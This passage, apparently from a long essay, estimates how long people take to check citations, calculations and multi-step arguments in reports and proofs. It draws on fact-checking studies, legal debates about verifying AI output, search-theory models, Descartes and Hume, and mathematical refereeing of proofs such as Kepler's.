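The most precise measurements come from people checking AI-written summaries of news stories. In *Attributable by Construction* (2026), three annotators judged whether the cited text supported each of 255 claims per system. They took 31 seconds per claim when the citation pointed to a passage, 14 seconds when it pointed to the exact words, and 9 seconds when the system also tied those words to one particular claim. Shorter quotations explain some of the gain in the last case. Citing the exact words instead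 of a passage can therefore cut checking time by more than half. But the annotators already had the news articles and only had to judge whether the cited text supported the claim.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic figure. Professional annotators checked claims from AI answers about rumours on Japanese social media, and had to find and record the passage that settled each one. They made 5,856 judgments in 294 hours, an average of three minutes each. That excludes the time to search for sources, since software had already collected up to ten web pages per claim. The annotators could not tell from these pages whether 29% of the claims were true. Each claim was a single proposition, while one citation in an expert report may have to support several.

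An average checking time may also combine quick checks with much longer ones. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020), volunteer fact-checkers' times fell into two clusters, probably because some claims are easy to check and others need a detailed investigation. The volunteers were bad at judging how hard a claim was, which makes it difficult to identify the hard citations in advance and budget time for them.

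Software can do part of this work too, but it raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and had an AI agent based on GPT-5 search for the cited cases. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misrepresented cases and 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Its overall detection rate was 84.4%, but the combined score they report implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. If a person followed up every warning, more than half of that work would go to sound citations.

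### Is the source good evidence?

A cited trial may report exactly what the author says it does and still be small, badly designed or contradicted by later trials. Checking for this means searching the rest of the literature as well as reading the cited source. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) says that verifying one claim in a research report this way can take hours, and that a report can contain hundreds of claims.

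Huang and colleagues also tested how well experts check reports. PhD-level specialists checked AI-written reports on questions they had posed themselves, in fields where they had published. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among the rest, and four-fifths of these contained a planted error. The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Even if they wrongly rejected every sound test claim, they also misjudged about a quarter of the planted errors. AI agents then challenged the verdicts with evidence, and the specialists only had to decide who was right. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding the evidence, though by then the specialists had also had more time with the claims.

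### Does checking cancel the time that AI saves?

As the GDPval estimates suggest, review time limits how much a fast AI draft can save. Yuvaraj argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that checking often leaves little or no saving in legal practice. On this view, the value of AI to a lawyer is the time it saves minus the time spent checking its output. Lawyers answer for the accuracy of everything they file, and the more they rely on AI, the more its mistakes harm their clients, so the need to check grows along with the savings. In a commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis.

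A critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that the argument has no timings to support it. It points out that lawyers already check the work of junior colleagues and expert witnesses, that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one, and that many litigators have long relied on summaries of cases they never read. A lawyer replied in the comments that the comparison fails for invented cases, because somebody who takes a case from a textbook will find it but can search for a long time for one that doesn't exist before giving up.

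Leigh Vickery of the legal services firm Level Legal takes a position somewhere between them in Law Journal Newsletters (2026), saying that checking is light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. But lawyers can safely check less only if they know where a tool fails. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that the American Bar Association's Opinion 512 allows less checking of a tool that earlier tests have shown to be reliable. Lawyers who have no such tests for their own kind of task must check everything or accept the risk.

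Both sides are partly right, because they are comparing AI with different ways of working. Lawyers who research a brief properly read the cases before citing them. If AI writes the brief, they still have to read the cases afterwards. That reading isn't extra work, and AI can save the time spent on writing and some of the searching. It would save nothing only if the extra work, such as hunting for invented cases, took as long as the drafting would have. For lawyers who never read the cases, proper checking is new work, although they arguably should have been doing it all along. Nobody in this debate has timed either kind of lawyer.

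Having an AI agent fact-check an article can cost more than 100 times as much as having a model write it. In *VEX-Bench*, this happened with two models that wrote an article for about 0.13 cents, which the agent then needed more than 20 cents to check. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents per article whichever model wrote it, while the cost of writing varied more than thirtyfold. For the most expensive writer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checking cost only 3.6 times as much as writing. The very high ratios therefore mostly reflect how cheap writing has become. They are also partly estimates, based on a price of 2.5 cents per web search, and they exclude the cost of any human who confirms the verdict.

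### Calculations

Redoing a sum takes seconds, but finding the right numbers to put into it takes longer. For their paper *Scrutinizer*, Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues (2020) had access to the checking records for the 2018 edition of the International Energy Agency's yearly report. Three experts had checked each of 1,539 statistical claims, a process that takes a team months. To test the claim that electricity demand grew by 3% in 2017, an expert had to pick the right table out of hundreds, find the figures for 2016 and 2017 and write a formula to compare them.

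Karagiannis and colleagues say that checking a claim takes several minutes. With a tool that suggests tables and formulas, the agency's fact-checkers took half the usual time and checked more than one claim a minute, which implies a little under two minutes per claim without it. Vague wording also slows checkers down, because someone who learns that the solar market grew by some percentage must still decide whether that counts as expanding "aggressively".

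People miss many spreadsheet errors even when they can inspect every formula. In *An Empirical Study of Spreadsheet Error-Finding Performance* (1993), Dennis Galletta and colleagues gave accountants and business students small spreadsheets with seeded errors, and the average participant found 56% of them. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko had 60 students look for eight seeded errors in one spreadsheet. They found 63% alone and 83% when they inspected it again in groups of three. Three students working independently should have found 95% between them if all the errors had been equally easy to find, so here too some were probably hard for everyone.

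Inspection of this kind can catch a wrong cell reference, an item missing from a total or a formula that somebody has overwritten with a number. It's less likely to reveal a false assumption that the formulas apply correctly. It also requires the spreadsheet, which readers of a report seldom have. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential paper on government debt and growth in 2010. Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student, could not reproduce the results until the authors sent the working file. Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin reported in 2013 that one formula averaged 15 countries instead of 20. Readers could not have found this error in the printed paper, because it didn't show which cells the formula covered.

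A computer can check some calculations, however, using only the numbers printed in the article. Psychologists usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (roughly, a measure of sample size) and a *p*-value, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. The *p*-value can be calculated from the other two numbers. A program called statcheck extracts all three from an article, recalculates the *p*-value and flags any mismatch that rounding can't explain. If an article reports a *t* statistic of 1.98 with 28 degrees of freedom and a *p*-value of 0.04, statcheck will get a *p*-value of about 0.058, which is no longer below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

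In *The Prevalence of Statistical Reporting Errors in Psychology (1985–2013)*, published in 2016, Michèle Nuijten and colleagues used the program statcheck to check more than 250,000 *p*-values from eight psychology journals. Half of the articles with such results had at least one mismatch, and one in eight had a mismatch that may have changed the conclusion about significance. When they later compared statcheck with manual checks, it detected 85% to 100% of the mismatches and had a false alarm rate of at most 4%, depending on the settings.

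Those rates apply only to the kind of errors statcheck looks for, in results it can read. It skips most results in tables and any that don't follow the standard format of the American Psychological Association. It doesn't check whether the researchers chose the right test or entered the data correctly, and three numbers that agree with one another can all be wrong. Programs that scan spreadsheets for suspicious formulas have performed worse. Salvatore Aurigemma and Panko tested two of them in 2014 on errors people had made naturally, and both did much worse than human inspectors.

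### The price of 40 citations and 20 calculations

The 10,000-word report takes about 42 minutes to read. The table gives the estimated time for one person to check the report's 40 citations and 20 calculations, depending on how much of the searching somebody else has already done. Each cited article is assumed to have 4,000 words and to be read at 202 words per minute, the rate that Soltan and colleagues measured for clinical text.

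| Task | Passages and formulas supplied | Likely sources collected | Checker finds everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that 40 sources exist | 35 seconds, by software | 35 seconds, by software | 40 minutes (assumed: 1 minute each) |
| Test whether they support the claims | 21 minutes (31 seconds each) | 2 hours (3 minutes each) | 13 hours 12 minutes (each article read once) |
| Redo 20 calculations | 20 minutes (1 minute each) | 40 minutes (2 minutes each) | 1 hour 40 minutes (assumed: 5 minutes each) |
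| Total | 41 minutes | 2 hours 41 minutes | 15 hours 32 minutes |
| Compared with reading the report | About the same | 3.8 times | 22 times |

The first column assumes that every citation comes with the relevant passage and that software suggests the formulas, which is true of very few reports. Its times also come from simpler material, so they are probably too low for an expert text. The last column may be too high for a skilled checker, who would search an article for "4%" before reading all of it, but it's too low if the sources are long or hard to obtain. The second column seems the most useful for planning if someone has already collected the sources. Niwa and colleagues and the energy agency both had three people check each claim, which would bring the second column's total to about eight hours of work.

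None of the columns includes time for checking whether the sources are good evidence. If the conclusion depends on five of the 40 citations and comparing each with the wider literature takes two hours (both figures are assumptions), that adds ten hours and brings the total in the last column to 25 hours 32 minutes.

At the error rates found in medical journals, about seven of the 40 citations would misreport their source, three of them seriously. If errors were independent, a report of this size would have a 96% chance of containing at least one serious quotation error. The true figure is presumably lower, because errors are concentrated in the work of careless authors. Still, a checker who opens all 40 sources and finds nothing wrong should wonder whether the author was unusually careful or the check was too quick.

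## How does checking time grow with the length of an argument?

The estimates for citations and calculations multiply a time per item by the number of items, so the estimated checking time doubles when a report has twice as many of each. The time to check steps is harder to estimate because steps depend on one another, and one wrong step can invalidate the conclusion. None of the studies cited so far timed checkers on short and long arguments of the same kind, so they can't show directly whether doubling an argument's length doubles the checking time. Simple models can still show what the growth depends on.

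### The same time for every step

In the simplest model, the checker spends a fixed time on each step, so checking time grows in proportion to length, as reading time does. At ten minutes a step, 30 steps take five hours and 60 steps take ten.

The result becomes less reliable as the argument gets longer. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 steps of the 10,000-word report are correct is then 0.99³⁰, or 74%. It falls to 55% for 60 steps and 37% for 100 steps.

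If ten minutes is enough to find 86% of flaws, the check reduces the average number of flaws from 0.3 to 0.04 in the 30-step argument and from 0.6 to 0.08 in the 60-step one. On average, the checker misses twice as many flaws in the longer argument despite being equally careful with both.

### The same reliability for the whole argument

People who rely on a long report want to be as sure that no serious flaw got through as they would be with a short one. To give them that assurance, the checker has to examine each step more thoroughly as the number of steps rises. The extra time this takes depends on how quickly the detection rate rises with the time spent on each step.

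*Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) credits the mathematician B. O. Koopman, whose wartime group founded search theory, with the detection formula that Lijo borrowed. *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection* (Koopman, 1956) treats separate glimpses of a target as essentially independent trials.

Suppose a checker glances at a flawed step every half-minute, and each glance has a 10% chance of revealing the flaw. The chance of missing it for five minutes is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the glances become shorter and more frequent, and the chance per glance shrinks in proportion, the chance of missing the flaw for five minutes approaches exp(−1), or 37%. (Here exp(*x*) means 2.718 to the power *x*.) In general, the chance that a flaw is still unfound after *t* minutes is exp(−*t*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time needed to find it, five minutes in this example.

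Lijo applies this law to a whole draft that has at most one error that matters. A model of length has to apply it to each step separately. Let an argument have *n* steps, each wrong with chance *e*, and let the checker spend *t* minutes on each. The average number of flaws they miss is *n* × *e* × exp(−*t*/*κ*). To keep this down to a chosen standard *d*, they need

*t* = *κ* ln(*ne*/*d*) minutes per step,

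and *nκ* ln(*ne*/*d*) minutes in total, where ln is the natural logarithm.

If *κ* = 5 minutes, *e* = 1% and *d* = 0.01 missed flaws (roughly a 1% chance of missing any), a checker needs 17 minutes per step for a 30-step argument, or about 8.5 hours in total. For a 60-step argument, they need 20.5 minutes per step, or about 20.5 hours in total. Doubling the number of steps doubles the reading time, from 42 to 84 minutes, but multiplies the checking time by 2.4.

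Holding reliability fixed makes checking slow, but checking time grows only a little faster than the text because the time per step grows logarithmically with length. Each doubling of length adds only 3.5 minutes per step, and the factor by which total checking time grows gets closer to two as arguments get longer.

The five-minute figure is an illustrative value from Lijo, and the total depends heavily on it. The untrained *BMJ* reviewers found errors at a rate implying a *κ* of 303 minutes for a whole paper. If that paper had 30 places where an error could occur, and the reviewers divided their time evenly among them, each place had a *κ* of about ten minutes. For the three practised scientists who looked for contradictions, the same conversion gives a little over one minute. The 30-step check would take 17 hours at the reviewers' rate and two hours at the scientists'.

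Holding reliability fixed may not be worth the time. In Lijo's model, a sensible checker stops when another minute of checking is likely to save less than a minute of later work. In Lijo's example, an error takes ten minutes to repair if the checker finds it and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. On those figures, a step with a 1% chance of being wrong deserves about 50 seconds. The checker would spend 25 minutes on all 30 steps and miss an average of 0.25 flaws. The 8.5-hour check is worthwhile only if a missed flaw would take about 250 hours to deal with, and the 20.5-hour check of 60 steps only if it would take about 500.

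If a missed flaw does the same harm in a long report as in a short one, the best time per step does not depend on the number of steps. As in the first model, checking time is then proportional to length, and long reports are less reliable. The second model suits people who must meet a set standard however long checking takes, such as the reviewers of a safety assessment.

### Comparing steps with one another

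Two steps can each look right and still contradict each other, perhaps because the author defined "treated patients" differently on pages 3 and 20. Neither model accounts for this, because both assume the checker can forget a step after testing it.

If a checker compared every step with every other, doubling the length of an argument would roughly quadruple the work. An argument of *n* steps has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to examine, so 30 steps give 435 pairs and 60 steps give 1,770. At an assumed minute per pair, checking would take 7 hours 15 minutes for 30 steps and 29 hours 30 minutes for 60.

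| Steps | Reading time | Ten minutes per step | Flaws missed at ten minutes per step | Time to miss at most 0.01 flaws | Time to compare every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42 minutes | 5 hours | 0.04 | 8.5 hours | 7.25 hours |
| 60 | 1 hour 24 minutes | 10 hours | 0.08 | 20.5 hours | 29.5 hours |
| 120 | 2 hours 48 minutes | 20 hours | 0.16 | 48 hours | 119 hours |

Nobody checks a report by comparing every pair of steps, and doing so is usually unnecessary. If ten steps use the same definition, a checker can compare each step with the definition, which takes ten comparisons, instead of comparing the steps with one another, which takes 45. Many other pairs of steps are unrelated, so they don't need to be compared.

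The shape of the argument matters too. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) describes several ways claims can depend on one another. In a chain each claim leads to the next, in a tree the claims branch, and in a star they all connect to one central question. With 30 claims, each of these patterns has 29 direct links. In a mesh, where claims support one another in many directions, the number can rise towards 435. Celik and Al-Hashimi expect problems to take more effort to trace as claims gain dependencies. They also describe a ring, in which claims support one another in a circle. A ring of 30 claims has only 30 links, but a checker could approve every one without noticing that nothing outside the circle supports the conclusion.

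Links between steps are easier to check when the author has marked them. The contradictions in the stem cell trial report were between numbers that no "therefore" connected, and most readers missed them. Even comparing every pair of statements would miss some contradictions. A report might say that 200 patients each attended exactly one of two clinics, that the first clinic saw 120 of them, and that the second saw 90. Any two of these statements are compatible, but all three together are not. Doubling the length of an argument from 30 steps to 60 increases the number of groups of three from 4,060 to 34,220.

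A checker will therefore realistically need to make between 29 and several thousand comparisons, depending on how the argument is structured and how clearly the author shows that structure. Listing definitions and assumptions at the front of a report should keep the growth in checking time closer to proportional to the argument's length.

### What breaks the models

Some steps are riskier than others. Suppose five of the 30 steps each have a 5% chance of being wrong and the other 25 each have a 0.2% chance, so the argument still has 0.3 flaws on average. The quickest plan leaves every step with the same small chance of an undetected flaw, a result that Lijo traces to Koopman. The checker spends 25 minutes on each risky step and nine on each of the others, for a total of 5.8 hours instead of 8.5. To follow this plan, the checker has to know which steps are risky, but the volunteer fact-checkers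 in *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* could not tell in advance which claims were hard.

Flaws also differ in how easy they are to see. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought the exponential law fairly realistic for many military searches but said it had "definite drawbacks" elsewhere. Richardson notes that searchers may not know how well their equipment detects the target, and that the exponential curve then no longer holds. Lijo tried other curves and found that the logarithmic rule fails on them. On one of them, a flaw missed in the first five minutes becomes less likely to be found with each further minute. If 63% of flaws are found in the first five minutes on both this curve and the exponential one, checking 30 steps takes 29 hours on this curve instead of 8.5, and checking 60 steps takes 84 hours instead of 20.5.

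A checker will never find a flaw that requires knowledge they lack, or notice a missing trial that the text does not mention. If an argument averages one flaw per 100 steps and one flaw in ten is of this kind, the checker will miss an average of 0.03 flaws in 30 steps and 0.06 in 60, however long they look. They then cannot meet a standard of 0.01 missed flaws, and a second checker with different knowledge would help more than extra hours from the first.

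The law can also underestimate how much a checker will find, because it assumes a searcher who looks around at random and often covers the same ground twice. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), random search sets a lower bound on what an organised search should achieve. To have a 79% chance of finding a target, a random searcher needs about twice the effort of one who sweeps the area in parallel lines with a perfect detector. If a checker could ask a fixed list of questions about each step and always recognise a wrong answer, one pass would find every flaw, and checking time would be proportional to length with no loss of reliability. The medical students and professors who looked directly at impossible numbers in the trial report were far less reliable than this.

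The 74% figure assumes that errors are independent. If errors tend to occur together because several steps rest on the same premise, the chance that all 30 steps are right may be higher. With a 1% chance of error at each step, the chance that all 30 are right must be between 70% and 99%, however the errors are related.

Extra steps do not always add risk. An author might support a conclusion with six separate arguments of five steps each, any one of which would be enough. If each argument has a 95% chance of being sound and they are independent, the chance that all six fail is less than one in ten million. But if all six use the same dataset, and it has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that they all fail is at least 1%. A checker would then do better to check the dataset than a seventh argument.

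The model also leaves out fatigue, although a 20.5-hour check takes nearly three working days. If flaws took twice as long to find in the second half of the 60 steps, a checker who kept to the original schedule would miss 0.044 flaws on average instead of 0.01. The reviewer studies did not measure how detection changes over a long session, so the size of this effect is a guess.

Prior knowledge shortens checking, and may affect the time more than any other factor. A checker who recognises 20 of the 30 steps as standard results has ten left to check, which takes 1.9 hours instead of 8.5. However, checkers may be wrong about what they know.

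### Depth, novelty and word count

The first two models treat 30 steps the same whether they form a single chain or are independent of each other. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, argue that the difference should matter. Writing about scientists who delegate work to AI, they say that a person has to reconstruct the reasoning behind a script or derivation before judging it. The effort grows with the depth of inference as well as with length, because someone who skips a level can miss errors that compound. The person who wrote the text already did this reasoning while writing it.

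Suppose, as a made-up example, that the time needed to find a flaw rises steadily along a chain, from five minutes at step 1 to ten at step 30, because the checker has to keep more earlier results in mind. Checking 30 steps to the same standard would then take about 13 hours. If the time kept rising at the same rate, 60 steps would take about 41 hours, more than three times as long. Two separate 30-step chains would take about 31 hours in total, so splitting the 60-step argument into two parts that someone can check separately would cut the time by about a quarter.

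Celik and Al-Hashimi go further and say that an argument's length does not show how long it takes to evaluate. A brief answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. They think evaluation time depends on how novel the claim is, what evidence exists, who is checking and what would follow from a mistake. A claim that an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days.

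Both papers offer arguments without timings, but they must be at least partly right. A 10,000-word report takes 42 minutes to read whether it contains ten steps or 100. With a *κ* of five minutes and the same standard as before, ten steps take 1.9 hours to check and 100 steps take 38 hours. An estimate of checking time based on word count would be the same for both.

Word count may still be useful for comparing reports of one kind, written to one template and checked by the same people. The longer ones probably have more steps, so an editor could reasonably budget checking time by the page. The prediction fails when someone uses that budget for a different kind of text, such as applying a budget based on literature reviews to a proof.

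### Descartes and Hume on long demonstrations

In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, an unfinished work of the 1620s, René Descartes distinguishes what a person can see to be true all at once from what they can only deduce in stages. Someone who has learned how A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E can work out how A relates to E only by remembering all four links. Their certainty about the conclusion therefore depends partly on memory, and Descartes adds that "the least oversight immediately breaks the chain."

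In Rule VII, Descartes's remedy is to run through the whole chain several times, faster each time, until the checker relies on memory for hardly anything. Selden and Selden similarly describe mathematicians who start a proof again if someone interrupts them. This repetition could add a lot of time. A checker who went back to the beginning after every new step would go over 465 steps in a 30-step argument and 1,830 in a 60-step one, although each repetition should be much quicker than the first. Descartes also recommends ordering the items into classes, so that the checker may need to examine only one class, or one member of each.

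Descartes thought that a person who did all this carefully could be certain of the conclusion. David Hume disagrees in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He argues that the rules of mathematics are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes, so a proof gives only a probability, which depends on the person's record and on the "simplicity or intricacy of the question". Hume observes that merchants know this, and that in long accounts they rely on the way the books are set up as well as on the accountant's skill.

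Hume adds that nobody can name the length at which a sum stops being certain, because even the longest sum consists of additions of two single numbers. If each addition were certain, the total would be too, so each must carry some small risk of error. If that risk is 0.1%, a sum of 1,000 additions has only a 37% chance of being right.

Up to this point, Hume's argument matches the first model. But Hume then argues that the estimate of one's own reliability is also fallible, so it needs a correction, which needs another correction, and so on without end. Each correction reduces the original confidence, until the result is a "total extinction of belief and evidence". *Hume's Pivotal Argument* (2018) explains that this means having no belief either way, rather than being sure that the claim is false. Hume doesn't expect anyone to give up their beliefs. He thinks people stop after the first correction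 or two because the reasoning becomes strained and has little influence on them. If he is right, a long argument can fail to convince a reader who has understood all of it, and the reader's lack of conviction is poor evidence of a flaw.

David Stove called the regress "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius", a verdict that *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes and calls extreme but not untypical. The main reply to the regress is that a new doubt need not lower the probability. A checker who reviews their record and finds they catch more errors than they had assumed should become more confident. Even if every correction lowered the probability, the total loss could be small. Successive reductions of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on for ever leave 98.9% of the original confidence.

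*Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise* accepts that most commentators find the fault there, but defends Hume. It reads Hume's probability as the force with which an idea strikes the mind, not a number attached to a proposition, and each doubt as replacing a simple train of thought with a more complicated one. That may well be what Hume meant, but it doesn't help someone deciding how far to trust a checked report. For that purpose the numbers matter, and the main reply seems correct.

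Hume's first correction still applies, however, and it makes checking take longer. Suppose the checker of the 30-step argument doesn't know whether they take 2.5 or 7.5 minutes on average to find a flaw, and considers the two equally likely. The average is still five minutes, but if they spend 17 minutes per step as before, they will miss 0.016 flaws on average instead of 0.01, because being slow adds more missed flaws than being fast prevents. To get back to 0.01, they would need about 20 minutes per step, which raises the total from 8.5 hours to 10.2.

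## How do experts check proofs that are too long or too hard to follow line by line?

In the model, a checker who keeps to a fixed standard needs 8.5 hours to check a 30-step argument. Mathematics journal referees spend about that long on an average paper. But a research proof can have hundreds of steps, and a single step can take an expert days, so most referees don't check every step. They look for the places where the proof is most likely to fail and trust much of the rest.

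### Difficulty at a given length

Two proofs of the same length can take very different amounts of time to check. In *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (2010), Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove asked 27 journal editors how many hours a referee should spend checking correctness. Only 13 replied, and many of those declined to give a figure because the time depends too much on the paper. The rest gave answers from 5 to 80 hours.

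*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors, and more than 100 referee reports. The interviewees said they spent eight to ten hours on an average paper. Some had spent 50 hours, and one remembered spending six weeks on nothing else. A referee who worked through 53 pages over several months said they were surprisingly well written and attributed the delay to the mathematics.

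| Text | Reading time | Checking time | Source of the checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal paper, 20 pages | 44 minutes | 5 to 80 hours | Editors' expectations (Geist and colleagues) |
| Difficult paper, 53 pages | 1 hour 56 minutes | Several months, probably part-time | Referee's report (Greiffenhagen) |
| Frederick Almgren's proof on minimal surfaces, 1,728 pages | 63 hours | A year, with luck | Estimate by the mathematician Thomas Hales (Geist and colleagues) |

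The reading times are based on an assumed 400 words per page and 182 words per minute, a speed that is surely too fast for mathematics. The 20-page length is also an assumption, since the editors were answering about papers in general. On these rough figures, checking a 20-page paper takes between 7 and 109 times as long as reading it. A working year of 2,000 hours is about 32 times the reading time of Almgren's proof, which is well inside that range even though the proof is 86 times as long as the 20-page paper. Difficulty seems to change the ratio of checking time to reading time more than length does.

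### What referees do instead

Editors told Greiffenhagen that a referee should first work out the structure of a proof, then find its turning points and read those closely. Experts often know in advance where the turning points are. One interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, because anyone who had thought about the problem knew the difficulty had to come there. Another, when refereeing a 34-page paper, read the first part carefully and simply believed the second because it was plausible.

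Referees also compare a paper with what they already know. If a lemma doesn't fit with earlier results, or the methods seem too weak for the theorem, they slow down and look for a mistake. Line Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians and, according to Greiffenhagen's summary, found that they typically checked in detail only the results that looked surprising or suspicious.

A third method is to test the theorem on examples. Rowland (2024), in *How to referee a math paper*, recommends this over reading the proof carefully to find mistakes in a theorem. Rowland has refereed more than 90 papers and felt afterwards that most of the reports were bad, because authors work on a proof for months and a referee can spare a few days or, "more realistically, hours". When Rowland finds a false theorem, the proof is usually fine but the authors have misstated what they meant, an error that a single counterexample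 exposes immediately.

Examples can also mislead. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, so a referee who tried ten or twenty values might believe it always does. But at *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

Finally, referees trust authors with a good record. Most mathematics journals tell the referee who wrote the paper, and editors said that referees read a paper more closely if its author is unknown or has moved into a new field. One editor thought the system would break down if referees checked every paper as closely as a new PhD's. Most papers get only one technical referee, so there is usually nobody else to check what that referee took on trust.

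### Do the substitutes work?

Greiffenhagen's interviewees mostly thought so. They said that serious mistakes in published papers are rare, and that when a result matters, other mathematicians use it and soon find out if it is wrong. Referees in mathematical fields also agree with one another unusually often. Geist and colleagues measured this with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when referees agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.78 for one mathematics conference and averaged 0.13 for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences. (This is agreement about whether to accept a paper, and two referees can agree because both trusted the same author.)

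The proof of Fermat's last theorem is a good example of successful refereeing. Nick Katz spent the summer of 1993 checking part of Andrew Wiles's manuscript and emailing him whenever a step was unclear. Wiles answered most of the questions easily, but one exposed a fundamental flaw that took until the following year to repair. Katz had earlier sat through Wiles's lectures on the same material without noticing the flaw.

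But serious mistakes would also seem rare if referees seldom found them. Neither Greiffenhagen nor Geist and colleagues planted errors in papers, so their work doesn't show what share of errors referees catch. The editors in the survey thought that only 52% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. Several of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that when someone finds an error after review, it is usually the author, and one had withdrawn a paper from a leading journal after finding a fatal mistake in the page proofs. Mistakes in papers that nobody uses may never be found.

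Trust in authors can also let an error go uncorrected for years. In 1998, a mathematician published an argument that a theorem by the Fields Medalist Vladimir Voevodsky was false, but Voevodsky did not accept this until 2013. Describing the episode in 2014, he concluded that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

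Much of the disagreement is about where the mistakes are. Suppose a proof has 60 steps, a flaw takes 20 minutes to find on average, and the referee has ten hours. A referee who spends ten minutes on each step will find 39% of the flaws. A referee who spends all ten hours on the six hardest steps will find 99% of the flaws there and none elsewhere. That is 79% of all the flaws if the hard steps contain 80% of them, but only 30% if the hard steps contain 30%. With these made-up numbers, concentrating on the hard steps is better whenever they contain more than about 40% of the flaws.

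Authors also know which steps are hard, and presumably take the most care over them. One editor told Greiffenhagen that mistakes have to be hidden somewhere, because otherwise the author would have seen them. So a referee who checks only the key steps can give good evidence that the main idea works, but much weaker evidence that the whole proof is right.

### Experts who disagree about short proofs

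Mathematicians can disagree about whether a proof is valid even when it is short enough to check completely. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Matthew Inglis and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short calculus argument was a valid proof. It derived the integral of 1/*x* by taking the rule for integrating other powers of *x* and letting the exponent approach −1. About a quarter accepted the argument, and applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds after seeing an objection that others had raised.

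The argument's conclusion is true, so the dispute was over whether its author had left out a step that needed justifying. Referees constantly face the same question. Greiffenhagen found that they report a "gap" far more often than a definite mistake, and often can't tell whether the gap is an error or something they failed to understand. A detection rate for such gaps would depend on whose standard of justification was used.

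In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Lara Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students as they judged whether short proofs were valid. The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more than the students did, which suggests that they were working out the unstated reasons why one line follows from another. The students spent a larger share of their time on the formulas. The mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether a proof was valid, even though the proofs were short.

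Inglis and Alcock found little sign that the mathematicians skimmed a proof for its structure before reading it closely, although mathematicians commonly say they do. Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos argued in a 2013 reply that the same recordings did show skimming. The proofs were only a few lines long, so we can't tell from them how people read 50 pages, where an overview is much more useful.

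### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof he had developed with help from a graduate student, Samuel Ferguson. Hales had reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to about 5,000 candidates and used computers to show that none was denser than the pyramid, which meant verifying more than 100,000 inequalities. The manuscript was 250 pages long, and the programs with their inputs and outputs took up three gigabytes.

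Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, assigned a dozen referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth in Budapest. They ran seminars on the proof for full academic years. Nobody could inspect all the code and data, so the referees tested whether the results were consistent, reconstructed the thinking behind each step and studied the logic of the programs. A single referee uses much the same methods in place of a line-by-line check on a 20-page paper.

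In 2002, about four years after the announcement, Fejes Tóth reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was sound. They had found no errors but could not certify it. MacPherson told Hales that they never would, because they had "run out of energy". The 99% was a judgement, and nobody had measured how often such panels are right.

The manuscript was harder to check because its five papers read like lab reports and their notation and definitions varied slightly, so the referees had to keep comparing distant passages. MacPherson had asked for a rewrite, but Hales and Ferguson did not want to spend another year on it. Skipping the rewrite probably added more than a year to the twelve referees' combined work.

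The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005. By then Hales had decided to have a computer check every step. He estimated that the project, called Flyspeck, would take 20 person-years. It began in January 2003 and ended in August 2014. Hales and 21 co-authors published the result in 2017 as *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. They used two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle.

The referees had been right about the theorem, but the original proof contained errors. Hales and five colleagues published corrections in 2010, and none of the errors invalidated the proof. At the rate used above, a person could read 250 pages in about nine hours. The estimate of twenty person-years is about 40,000 hours, more than 4,000 times as long. It covers the computer calculations as well as the text, and the team had to build many of its tools, so later projects may take less time.

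### Marking AI-written proofs

AI systems now write research-level proofs faster than experts can check them. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests these systems on problems that its contributors have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 experts judged 39 proofs that four AI systems had written for ten problems. Each proof could be up to 12 pages long and went to two or three referees, who did not know which system had written it.

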